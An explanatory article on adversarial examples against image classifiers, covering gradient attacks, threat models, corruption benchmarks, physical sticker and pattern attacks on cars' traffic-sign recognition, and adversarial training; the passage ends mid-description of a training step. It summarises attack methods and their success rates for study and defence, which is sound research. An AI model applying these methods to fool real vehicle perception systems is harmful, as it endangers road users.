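# Security defences against adversarial examples and their use in deep-learning safety

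## What are adversarial examples, and how does safety differ from security?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or constructed to make a neural network give a wrong output. For example, a network correctly labels a photograph of a pig, but after an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, it labels the new picture an airliner. This is the first example in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes.

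The weakness is older than modern image recognition. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces it to theoretical work from 1988 and to spam filters, which researchers learned to evade in 2004. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which described the weakness in deep networks. They reported that an imperceptible change to a picture could switch a network's answer more or less at will, and that pictures made to fool one network often fooled others with different designs or training data. Security researchers have been building defences ever since, but attackers soon broke most of them. The weakness remains, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes it across a family of image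 networks.

Developers of driver assistance and medical imaging systems face a related problem that doesn't involve an attacker. Fog, a low sun or a dirty lens can also cause errors in a network's output. If these errors share a cause with those produced by adversarial examples, defences against adversarial examples might reduce both, and safety engineers could use much of the existing security work with little extra effort. Judging whether this happens requires some tools from both fields.

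### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$ and returns a label. For an image, $x$ is a list of the pixels' brightness values. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines a neural network classifier layer by layer. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds them up with a constant called a bias, and, in the most common design, replaces a negative result with zero. The last layer has one unit per possible label, and the network returns the label whose unit has the highest value. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, $\theta$.

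The loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, is a number that measures how bad the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ is on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. It is close to zero when the network puts nearly all its confidence on the right label and large when it is confident of a wrong one. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over many labelled examples small. A modern network has far too many parameters for trial and error, so training relies on the gradient, a list of slopes that give how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The training program moves every parameter slightly against its slope, recomputes the slopes, and repeats this many thousands of times.

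The same calculus works on the input. Hold the parameters fixed, compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and the result is a map of which pixels to brighten and which to darken in order to make the answer worse. The lecture notes of Mądry and colleagues set the two problems next to each other. Training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta, x, y),$$

and an attack solves

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

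where $\delta$ is the change to the input and $\Delta$ is the set of changes open to the attacker. On their view nobody should find the vulnerability surprising. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on examples from some distribution, and nothing in that objective concerns a person who searches for the worst point near each example.

### One step and many steps

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

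$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the list of pixel slopes, and the sign function keeps only their signs. Every pixel with a non-zero slope therefore moves by exactly $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. The attack requires one gradient computation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A shift of 0.25 is visible, but people still read such digits easily. On a photograph from ImageNet, a much larger collection, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 changed the label. That is roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store.

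Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. For example, a linear classifier might add up 1,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, and answer "stop sign" when the total is above zero. An attacker can lower the score by shifting every input by 0.01, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so all 1,000 together lower it by 1.0, and a sign that had scored 0.6 now scores −0.4. In general, the score changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of each shift, $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if each pixel still changes by only 0.01.

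Random noise of the same size changes the score much less. If the direction of each shift is random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.03 (0.001 times the square root of 1,000). As a result, a network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on digits with random shifts of $\pm\epsilon$ in each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits.

A single step has a weakness of its own. The slopes are accurate only near the starting point, and a deep network's loss bends as the input moves. The stronger and now standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes each time:

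$$x^{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of one step, and the clip operation keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The name is slightly misleading because the attack increases the loss, which is equivalent to descent on the loss with its sign reversed. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the permitted range and run the procedure several times.

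Such a climb is not guaranteed to reach the worst point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point mattered by running the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The runs ended at many points far apart, but the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that an attack using only slopes will rarely do much better than projected gradient descent. They acknowledged that the experiment could not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss.

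The deeper cause remains in dispute. Goodfellow and colleagues held that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear toy case. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements against this: an image and its attacked version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network bent more along the attack direction than along a random one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) instead blame networks for packing more features (internal representations of things such as an edge or a texture) into a layer than the layer has units. Packed features overlap, so an attacker can nudge many of them slightly and have the overlaps add up in one target feature. In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, more packing went with more vulnerability, and training on attacks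 reduced the packing. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only whether training on attacks reduces packing, and only through an indirect measure. Overlap is therefore a plausible contributor, but how much of the effect it explains is unknown. Without an agreed theory, researchers can't work out on paper which defences should help against accidents, so they have to measure it.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

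A claim that a network is "robust" means little until someone specifies what it is robust against. Security researchers specify this with a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

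Some attackers accept any wrong label, while others need a particular one. With a malware filter, an attacker gains when a malicious program is labelled harmless, but gains nothing when a harmless program is labelled malicious.

A threat model usually limits the attacker with a perturbation budget, again written $\epsilon$, which is the largest change to an input that it allows, measured by a chosen distance. The max-norm distance, $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel. The Euclidean distance, $\ell_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so an attacker can use the whole budget on a few pixels or spread it across many. The attack on the toy classifier has a max-norm size of 0.01 but a Euclidean size of about 0.32, so a budget is meaningful only when its distance is stated.

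A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its design and parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send it inputs and read the answers. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box. Keeping a network secret protects it less than one might expect, because an attacker can estimate the gradients from the answers, and recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute network, find adversarial examples that fool it, and use them against the original. Carlini and colleagues therefore follow an old rule of cryptography and assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. An adaptive attack is one designed with this knowledge to beat a specific defence.

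Researchers who use the small-budget threat model know it is a convenience, and Carlini and colleagues call it highly limited. They justify it on the grounds that a network that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, though a network that withstands tiny changes may still fail. Real attackers often do not use gradients. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. Blur can also occur in camera images by accident.

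### Harm by accident and harm on purpose

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by whether harm is intended, and illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends Bob over a noisy line. Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public rule, so that Bob can detect damage. Bob applies the same rule to the message he receives and compares the two numbers. If noise has flipped a few bits, they will almost always differ. But if a forger, Eve, changes the message in transit, she can use the public rule to compute and attach a new checksum, and Bob will find nothing wrong. To let Bob detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she computes from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

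The damaged message could be identical in the two cases, but Eve chooses the damage with the check in mind. On this account, safety is protection against harm that nobody intends, such as accidents and malfunctions, and security is protection against harm that someone causes on purpose. An authentication code would catch line noise as well as Eve's changes, though it requires managing keys, whereas a checksum does nothing against Eve. The analogy gives no reason to expect that every neural-network defence that stops an attacker will also stop an accident, because an authentication code detects any change to the message, while a defence against adversarial examples usually covers only small changes.

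Others define the terms differently. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, note that safety has traditionally concerned harm that a system does to its surroundings, while security has concerned harm that outsiders do to the system. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, by contrast, counts malicious use as a safety matter. The split has also affected research programmes. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran a separate programme on that topic. Intent is a clearer basis for comparing defences, though some cases are still hard to classify. Qi and colleagues mention users who feed a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. A security failure can also become a safety failure,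 as when an attacker hijacks a car and causes a crash.

Intent also changes how engineers assess risk. With enough data, they can estimate how often accidents happen, but those frequencies don't constrain an attacker. Qi and colleagues point out that a fault that chance would trigger once in a million times may work every time for someone who controls the trigger. A safety engineer can reasonably accept such a fault if the harm is small, but a security engineer has to assume that somebody will find it.

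### From a weak network to an accident

Safety engineers have their own terms for how a network's weakness leads to harm. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020), a paper on highly automated driving (HAD) from Volkswagen and the car-parts maker Valeo, uses "insufficiency" for a lasting weakness of a trained deep neural network (DNN) that stays hidden until certain inputs trigger it. This produces a measurable error, such as a missed pedestrian, a false detection or a wrong position. The error may then lead to a failure of the whole system, such as unnecessary braking, or it may have no effect because the situation is harmless or another part of the car compensates.

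*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, 2024) aligns a newer version of the chain with the automotive standard ISO 21448 and applies it to two stop-sign examples. In the first, somebody has placed an adversarial patch in the scene, the network misses the sign, and the car may drive on. In the second, there is no attacker, but the sign's design never appeared in the training data. The network again gets it wrong, but if it mistakes the sign for another that also requires stopping, the car stops and no hazard follows.

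Sämann and colleagues sort the insufficiencies into five groups:

- **Generalisation.** Accuracy drops when the data differ from the training data. A network trained on European-looking cities does worse in Asia, and a new camera lens or mounting angle can have a similar effect.
- **Robustness.** Accuracy drops because something disturbs the input: dust, raindrops or smashed insects on the sensor, lost data packets, or an adversarial sticker.
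- **Explainability.** Nobody can say rigorously which features of the input, or which learned rules, led to a decision.
- **Plausibility.** The output makes no physical sense, such as a pedestrian of impossible size or position, or the network attaches high confidence to a wrong answer.
- **Efficiency.** The network needs too much time, memory or computation. In a car this also limits how many backup networks the hardware can run.

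The grouping is a working list of different kinds of items. Poor explainability, for example, does not itself cause wrong outputs, but it makes their causes harder to find. The second group matters most for the transfer of defences because it includes both the insect on the lens and the attacker's sticker. Grouping them together suggests that one remedy might work for both, although Abrecht and colleagues point out that very different triggers can produce the same wrong output and may need different countermeasures.

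### An average and a worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned the difference between insect and sticker into two formulas. A common corruption is a disturbance that arises without an attacker, such as noise, blur, snow or compression. Let $C$ be a collection of such corruptions, weighted by how often they occur, and let $D$ be the distribution of labelled images. Corruption robustness is

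$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big],$$

which in words is the share of correct answers, averaged over corruptions and images. For adversarial robustness they give

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\; P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big),$$

with $b$ the budget. Read literally, this expression fixes a single change $\delta$ for all images at once. The attacks described above compute a new $\delta$ for each image, and the figure that matches them is stricter:

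$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\big).$$

An image counts as a success only if no permitted change makes the network err.

A network's average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ enormously. If a network errs on one in 1,000 of the permitted changes to every image, its average accuracy is 99.9% but its worst-case accuracy is zero. The two measures also cover different changes, since corruptions are often large and don't depend on the network, while adversarial perturbations are small and tailored to it. A good score on one therefore doesn't logically imply a good score on the other. The average is also easier to estimate. A few hundred random samples give a fair estimate, but nobody can try every permitted change to find the worst case, so a failed attack doesn't prove that other attacks would fail.

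To measure the average, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. The types fall into four families:

| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
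| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Under the rules, researchers should not train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network copes with disturbances that are new to it. For each type, the score is the sum of the network's error rates at the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, the network whose 2012 success started the boom in deep learning. The mean over the 15 types, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scored 76.7. Most of that gain came from its better performance on clean pictures, where its error was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted the clean error to measure only how much each network deteriorated, they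 found almost no progress between the two generations.

Their second benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests whether a network's label stays stable as a picture changes very slightly from frame to frame. Each sequence has more than 30 frames and uses one of ten perturbations, such as sliding the picture sideways one pixel at a time, tilting it or brightening it. The main score is the flip probability, the chance that the label changes from one frame to the next or, for noise, differs from the label for the clean first frame. The networks of the time often changed their labels where a person would not have, even though no attacker had chosen the perturbations.

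The meaning of an ImageNet-C score depends on when the network was trained. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that networks now learn from huge collections of web images, which already contain plenty of blur, noise and compression. A good score once reflected an ability to cope with something new, but it may now reflect familiarity with the corruption, and scores have levelled off near the top. Their replacement benchmark uses six artificial distortions that are rare even on the web, such as mosaics of other pictures and scattered stickers. The best networks matched or beat the best of 19 people tested on it in a laboratory. ImageNet-C results from before the web-scale era are still useful for comparing defences trained on equal data, but they are a poor guide to how today's largest vision systems cope with corruptions such as snow.

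### The kinds of defence

Security research has produced a handful of basic approaches, and safety engineers have also adopted several of them. NIST judges that adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification have withstood strong attacks, but that each reduces accuracy or requires more computation.

- **Adversarial training** attacks the training examples while the network is learning and trains it on the attacked versions with their correct labels.
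- **Certified defences** supply a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated budget alters the output. Randomised smoothing gets there by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and formal verification by analysing the network's own arithmetic.
- **Input transformations** compress, filter or coarsen an input before it reaches the network, in the hope of destroying the attacker's pattern.
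- **Changes to the network or its training**, such as defensive distillation, in which one network learns from the output probabilities of another, aim to make the output less sensitive to small changes. Some defences of this sort turned out to be gradient masking: they hide the slopes that attacks use and leave the errors in place.
- **Detectors** try to recognise a hostile input and reject it.
- **Redundancy** combines several networks, or several sensors such as a camera and a laser scanner, so that an attacker has to fool more than one.

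## Why do adversarial examples matter when nobody is attacking?

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for studying defences, and only one involves a real attacker. The other two are to learn how badly a network can fail in surroundings that vary unpredictably, and to learn how far machine learning still is from human abilities. Networks that match people on ordinary photographs can do no better than random guessing under attack.

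The concern about unpredictable surroundings is the most useful one for safety engineers. An attack searches for errors the network already has. If rain, dirt or sensor noise can trigger the same errors, an attack is a quick way to find them. This argument depends on how much the errors found by attacks overlap with those triggered by ordinary conditions.

### What random testing misses

Suppose a system fails on one in a billion random disturbances. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault:

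$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.001.$$

If a system fails on one input in a billion, an engineer would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. Such rare faults can still matter. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces a billion frames in just over a year of running continuously, and 10,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day produce that many daily. Successive frames look alike, so they are not independent tests, but the figures give the scale. An attack uses the gradient of the loss to search for errors, so it doesn't have to find them by chance. If a strong attacker can't make the system fail, Carlini and colleagues count that as strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't either.

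*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a network whose errors were missed by random testing but found by a search. The network had to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lay on, in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it classified 20 million new random points without error. A gradient search confined to the sphere it started on still found errors. On the inner sphere, these were on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

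The same experiments show why a successful attack may not indicate how likely accidents are. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues estimated an error rate of about $10^{-20}$ for a simpler network whose decision boundary they could work out exactly, yet adversarial examples still existed. Testing a billion random inputs a second would produce an error about once in 3,000 years. A successful attack proves that a fault exists, but a safety engineer also needs to know how often ordinary conditions will trigger it.

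### From errors in noise to errors nearby

How often a network errs in Gaussian noise is mathematically related to how close an attacker should expect to find an error. Gaussian noise adds to each pixel value an independent random number drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) studied this relationship in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

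Suppose the network classifies an image $x_0$ correctly, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear classifier. The network misclassifies every point beyond the boundary. Let $d$ be the Euclidean distance from $x_0$ to the boundary, which is also the size of the smallest change that causes an error.

Now let $w$ be the direction that points straight at the boundary, scaled to length 1. A noise pattern $z$ carries the image across when its component along $w$ is larger than $d$, that is, when $w \cdot z > d$. Movement in any other direction runs parallel to the boundary and makes no difference. The component $w \cdot z$ is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so it also follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. This holds however many pixels the image has. The share of noisy copies that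 the network gets wrong is therefore

$$\mu = P(w \cdot z > d) = \Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ is negative for error rates below one half, so the distance comes out positive.

Ford and colleagues work through an example with noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error lies at a distance of about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so this noise typically moves it by $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.54. A network can therefore classify 99 out of 100 noisy copies correctly and still have an error more than 20 times closer than a typical copy. If an image had only three numbers, a typical noisy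 copy would lie about 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

Geometry explains the difference. The noisy copies lie close to the surface of a sphere around the clean image, and the boundary cuts off a cap containing 1% of that surface. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface is close to its equator, so a boundary that cuts off even 1% must pass near the clean image at the centre.

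The formula also shows that a large change in the error rate under noise corresponds to a small change in the distance to the nearest error. At the same noise level, an error rate of one in a million puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.48, and one in a billion puts it at 0.60. Reducing the error rate ten-million-fold, from 1% to one in a billion, therefore forces an attacker to make a perturbation only 2.6 times larger. The same relationship is encouraging for a safety engineer, because a defence that moved a flat boundary from 0.23 to 0.60 would almost eliminate errors in this noise.

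### How closely real networks follow the formula

Real networks have curved decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured how much the curvature matters. They used several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some with ordinary training, some trained on noisy images and one trained on adversarial examples. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. The network trained on adversarial examples deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. All these distances are upper limits, since the search may have missed closer errors.

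The formula is less accurate for individual images. For one CIFAR-10 image, it predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at $\sigma = 0.08$. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at 0.246, and an attack aimed at the poodle label found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, where the network labelled the image "indri", a kind of lemur. Errors found with noise therefore give a fair estimate of the distance to the same kind of error, but testing with noise can miss a different kind of error that is much nearer.

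Ford and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices of image space, each containing a clean image, a misclassified image found by adding random noise, and a misclassified image found by an attack. In their main examples, both errors lay in one connected region with a nearly straight edge, and the attack error differed only in being closer to the clean image. In another slice, the model gave the two errors different labels. The shared regions are the most direct evidence that an attack and random noise can expose the same fault.

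### A limit that holds for every network

Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that does not assume a flat boundary. By this theorem, among all regions that noisy images enter with a given probability, say 1%, a region with a single flat edge has the fewest noisy images within any given distance of it. If the network's errors form a region of any other shape, noisy images are on the whole at least as close to an error. So whatever the network's design, at least half of all noisy images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, or 0.23 in the example.

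The theorem applies to noisy images and guarantees nothing about the clean one. A network might err only on images more than 5.7 away from a clean CIFAR-10 photograph. With $\sigma = 0.1$, about 1% of noisy copies are that far away. A typical noisy copy, at a distance of 5.54, is less than 0.2 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean photograph is more than 5.7 from any error. Real training can produce a milder form of this mismatch. Ford and colleagues tested a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained on attacks, and found that it resisted small changes but handled noise worse than an ordinary classifier.

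When Ford and colleagues attacked noisy images on five networks, the distances to the nearest errors were already close to the theoretical maximum. A defence therefore can't push errors much further from noisy images unless it also lowers the error rate in noise. For this reason, they regard research on attacks and research on corruptions as two approaches to essentially the same problem. Their result also means that an engineer can't fully separate adversarial robustness from robustness to Gaussian noise, although some safety specialists in automated driving treat adversarial robustness as mainly a security issue and corruption robustness as the one that matters for safety.

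### Do attacks point to ordinary mistakes?

In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) tested whether adversarial attacks can help find mistakes that a classifier makes with high confidence on unaltered images, such as calling a light-coloured dog a cat because all the dogs in its training data were dark. For each image, they measured how much an attack had to change it to switch the classifier's label, and compared this with the typical amount for images classified with similar confidence. They then checked the true labels of the images that were unusually easy to attack.

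A classifier that is less than 100% confident is expected to make some mistakes, so the researchers divided the number of errors they found by the number its confidence implied. The search found more errors than implied, even though they had first adjusted the confidence scores to match actual accuracy on separate data. This makes general overconfidence a less likely explanation. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021), a follow-up, compared a similar search with four alternatives, including random selection. That search generally found more errors than confidence implied, though it did not always find the most of the five methods.

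Bennette and colleagues also describe earlier work by Stock and Cisse, who looked for the images that needed the least change to switch label. Through these images, they found that a classifier confidently labelled street lights against a blue sky as traffic lights. A driver-assistance engineer would want to know about this fault, which can cause trouble without an attacker.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022). With photographs, researchers often can't tell whether an error is a blunder or a reasonable answer to an ambiguous picture. Kindermans and Staats therefore trained a network on generated images of squiggly curves to detect whether each curve crossed itself. A program could compute the right answer for any curve, generate 66 million training images, and estimate how far a curve was from one with the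 opposite answer.

The network was right on 98.75% of new images, and its few mistakes were mostly on hard cases. Of the misclassified curves, 53% lay very close to the true dividing line between the classes, compared with 6% of all curves. A barely visible adversarial change to the pixels cut accuracy to 12.86%. Unlike the ordinary test errors, these errors affected easy and hard curves alike, including many curves with a large, obvious loop.

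Kindermans and Staats traced the difference to the pixel changes, which produced images the curve-drawing program would never have made. When they let the attack alter only the curve, so the result was still a genuine squiggle, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. They then trained a network on curves with Gaussian noise added to the pixels. The original pixel attack reduced this network's accuracy only to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were on hard curves.

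These results fit those of Ford and colleagues better than they first appear to, because although the attack errors differed from mistakes on clean images, training on random disturbances removed most of them. The attacks in this experiment exposed a weakness on disturbed inputs, and fixing it would still leave the hard clean cases. Kindermans and Staats are cautious about photographs, which have less reliable labels and far fewer training examples. Even with squiggles, a noise-trained network's accuracy under attack was 88.52% when they doubled the height and width of the images and scaled the attack to match.

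### Would a real attacker bother with tiny changes?

In well over fifty defence papers, the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) question whether this standard threat model describes any real threat. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need a change that people can't distinguish from the original, and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind the visible changes, and spammers make their images from scratch.

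The main example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss one can put a bag over it or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The wind also blows signs over, some junctions are missing signs, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A car has to handle all of these even when nobody is attacking. Crude attacks therefore resemble accidents more closely than attacks that make tiny changes to an image, which weakens the case for using defences against tiny changes as a safety measure.

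A second argument is that many of the defences Gilmer, Adams and colleagues reviewed raise the error rate on unaltered images. The higher error rate makes what they call the test set attack more successful. In this attack, the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the network will misclassify the next input. The effect on safety is more direct, because every extra error on an ordinary image is a possible accident.

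Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this analysis. He argued that the errors that matter in security are those an attacker can easily find and reliably reproduce, even if they make up a negligible share of possible inputs. He also said that researchers should weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack according to the conditions in which a system will run. In one comparison, a defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. When nobody is attacking, that share is zero, so a defence that reduces ordinary accuracy must make up for the loss by handling accidental disturbances better.

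The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) reports that claims about security are sometimes exaggerated and that a threat model may describe an attacker who doesn't exist. But it lists the lack of robustness as a separate reason to study adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, but their argument about worst-case testing doesn't depend on such a motive.

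### Stickers and patches on real roads

Physical attacks are a better guide to accidents than pixel changes, because the altered object has to fool a camera from several distances and angles. Attackers print stickers that hide a road sign from a detector, or posters that make the detector report a sign that isn't there. A patch can make a detector miss every object in an image, even if it doesn't touch any of them. Similar errors can happen without an optimised pattern. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenfeld in which moving an ordinary object around the background sometimes made a detector miss or mislabel other objects.

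Results on research models overstate the danger to the cars people drive. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested sign-hiding stickers on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks, prepared each against two publicly available detectors, and drove the cars towards stop signs and 25 mph signs on an empty rooftop car park. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

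Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is one reason for the failures. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still registered the sign. If a car has this kind of memory, a sticker has to hide the sign whenever the car might detect it, whereas a false sign needs to fool the car only once. They calculate that some hiding attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% on the usual measures succeed at most 6.6% of the time against a system with memory.

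Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one model without it resisted every sticker and the model that was fooled had it. Still, the design suggests that a safeguard outside the network can protect against both accidents and attacks. A car that keeps a detected sign in memory should also cope when glare or a passing lorry briefly hides the sign. In both cases, the drawback is that a single false detection can persist until the car has passed the spot.

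Attacks that make detectors report nonexistent signs have since become more effective. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to design patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that detectors identify as road signs. The patterns succeeded in an average of 83.3% of physical tests across different distances, angles and lighting. On the sign-recognition systems of two commercial car brands, the rate was 97%. An attacker could print such a pattern on a billboard, a shirt or the back of a van.

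Harmless logos and pictures already appear in these places, so the attack resembles a plausible accident. However, Ma and colleagues optimised their patterns to deceive, so their success rate does not show how often an ordinary advertisement would be mistaken for a stop sign. An engineer would have to measure that on ordinary roadside images.

### Beyond Gaussian noise

The link between noise and attacks depends on Gaussian noise spreading equally in every direction, including the one an attacker would choose. Fog instead moves an image a long way in a few particular directions, because it lightens large areas together and flattens the contrast. The number of errors a network has close to the original image therefore may not predict whether it fails in fog. Ford and colleagues found that training on either attacks or noise made networks better at handling noise but worse in severe fog and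 low contrast.

Even a network that is robust to noise may fail when a second ordinary disturbance is added. One of their ImageNet networks, trained on noisy images, was 57% accurate under the most severe Gaussian noise in the ImageNet-C benchmark. Its accuracy was only 10% on the benchmark's published files, which contain similar noise but were also JPEG-compressed. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

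The derivation doesn't cover rare objects either, but for a different reason. It starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and assumes that the disturbance doesn't change the right label. If a sign design was missing from the training data, the network may misclassify even a clear picture of it, and then there is no correctly classified image from which to measure a distance.

When a network is used in a new place, the whole collection of images changes, including the road markings, buildings and signs in them. The distance from the old images to the nearest image the network gets wrong doesn't determine how it will treat the new ones.

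## Does training on attacks protect a network against ordinary disturbances?

In adversarial training, a network learns from attacked versions of its own training images. Security researchers have used this defence for more than a decade, and developers have since adapted it to language models. It protects image networks against only some ordinary disturbances. They can become much better at handling noise, but they often get worse in fog and on undisturbed images.

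### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep the loss small even after an attacker has changed each image in the most harmful way the budget allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues wrote this as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem and the outer part is the trainer's. The training program approximates the worst change with projected gradient descent. One training step goes as follows:

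1. The program takes a batch of images, often 128, with their correct labels.
2. It attacks each image, typically in ten small steps, and recomputes the pixel slopes before each one.
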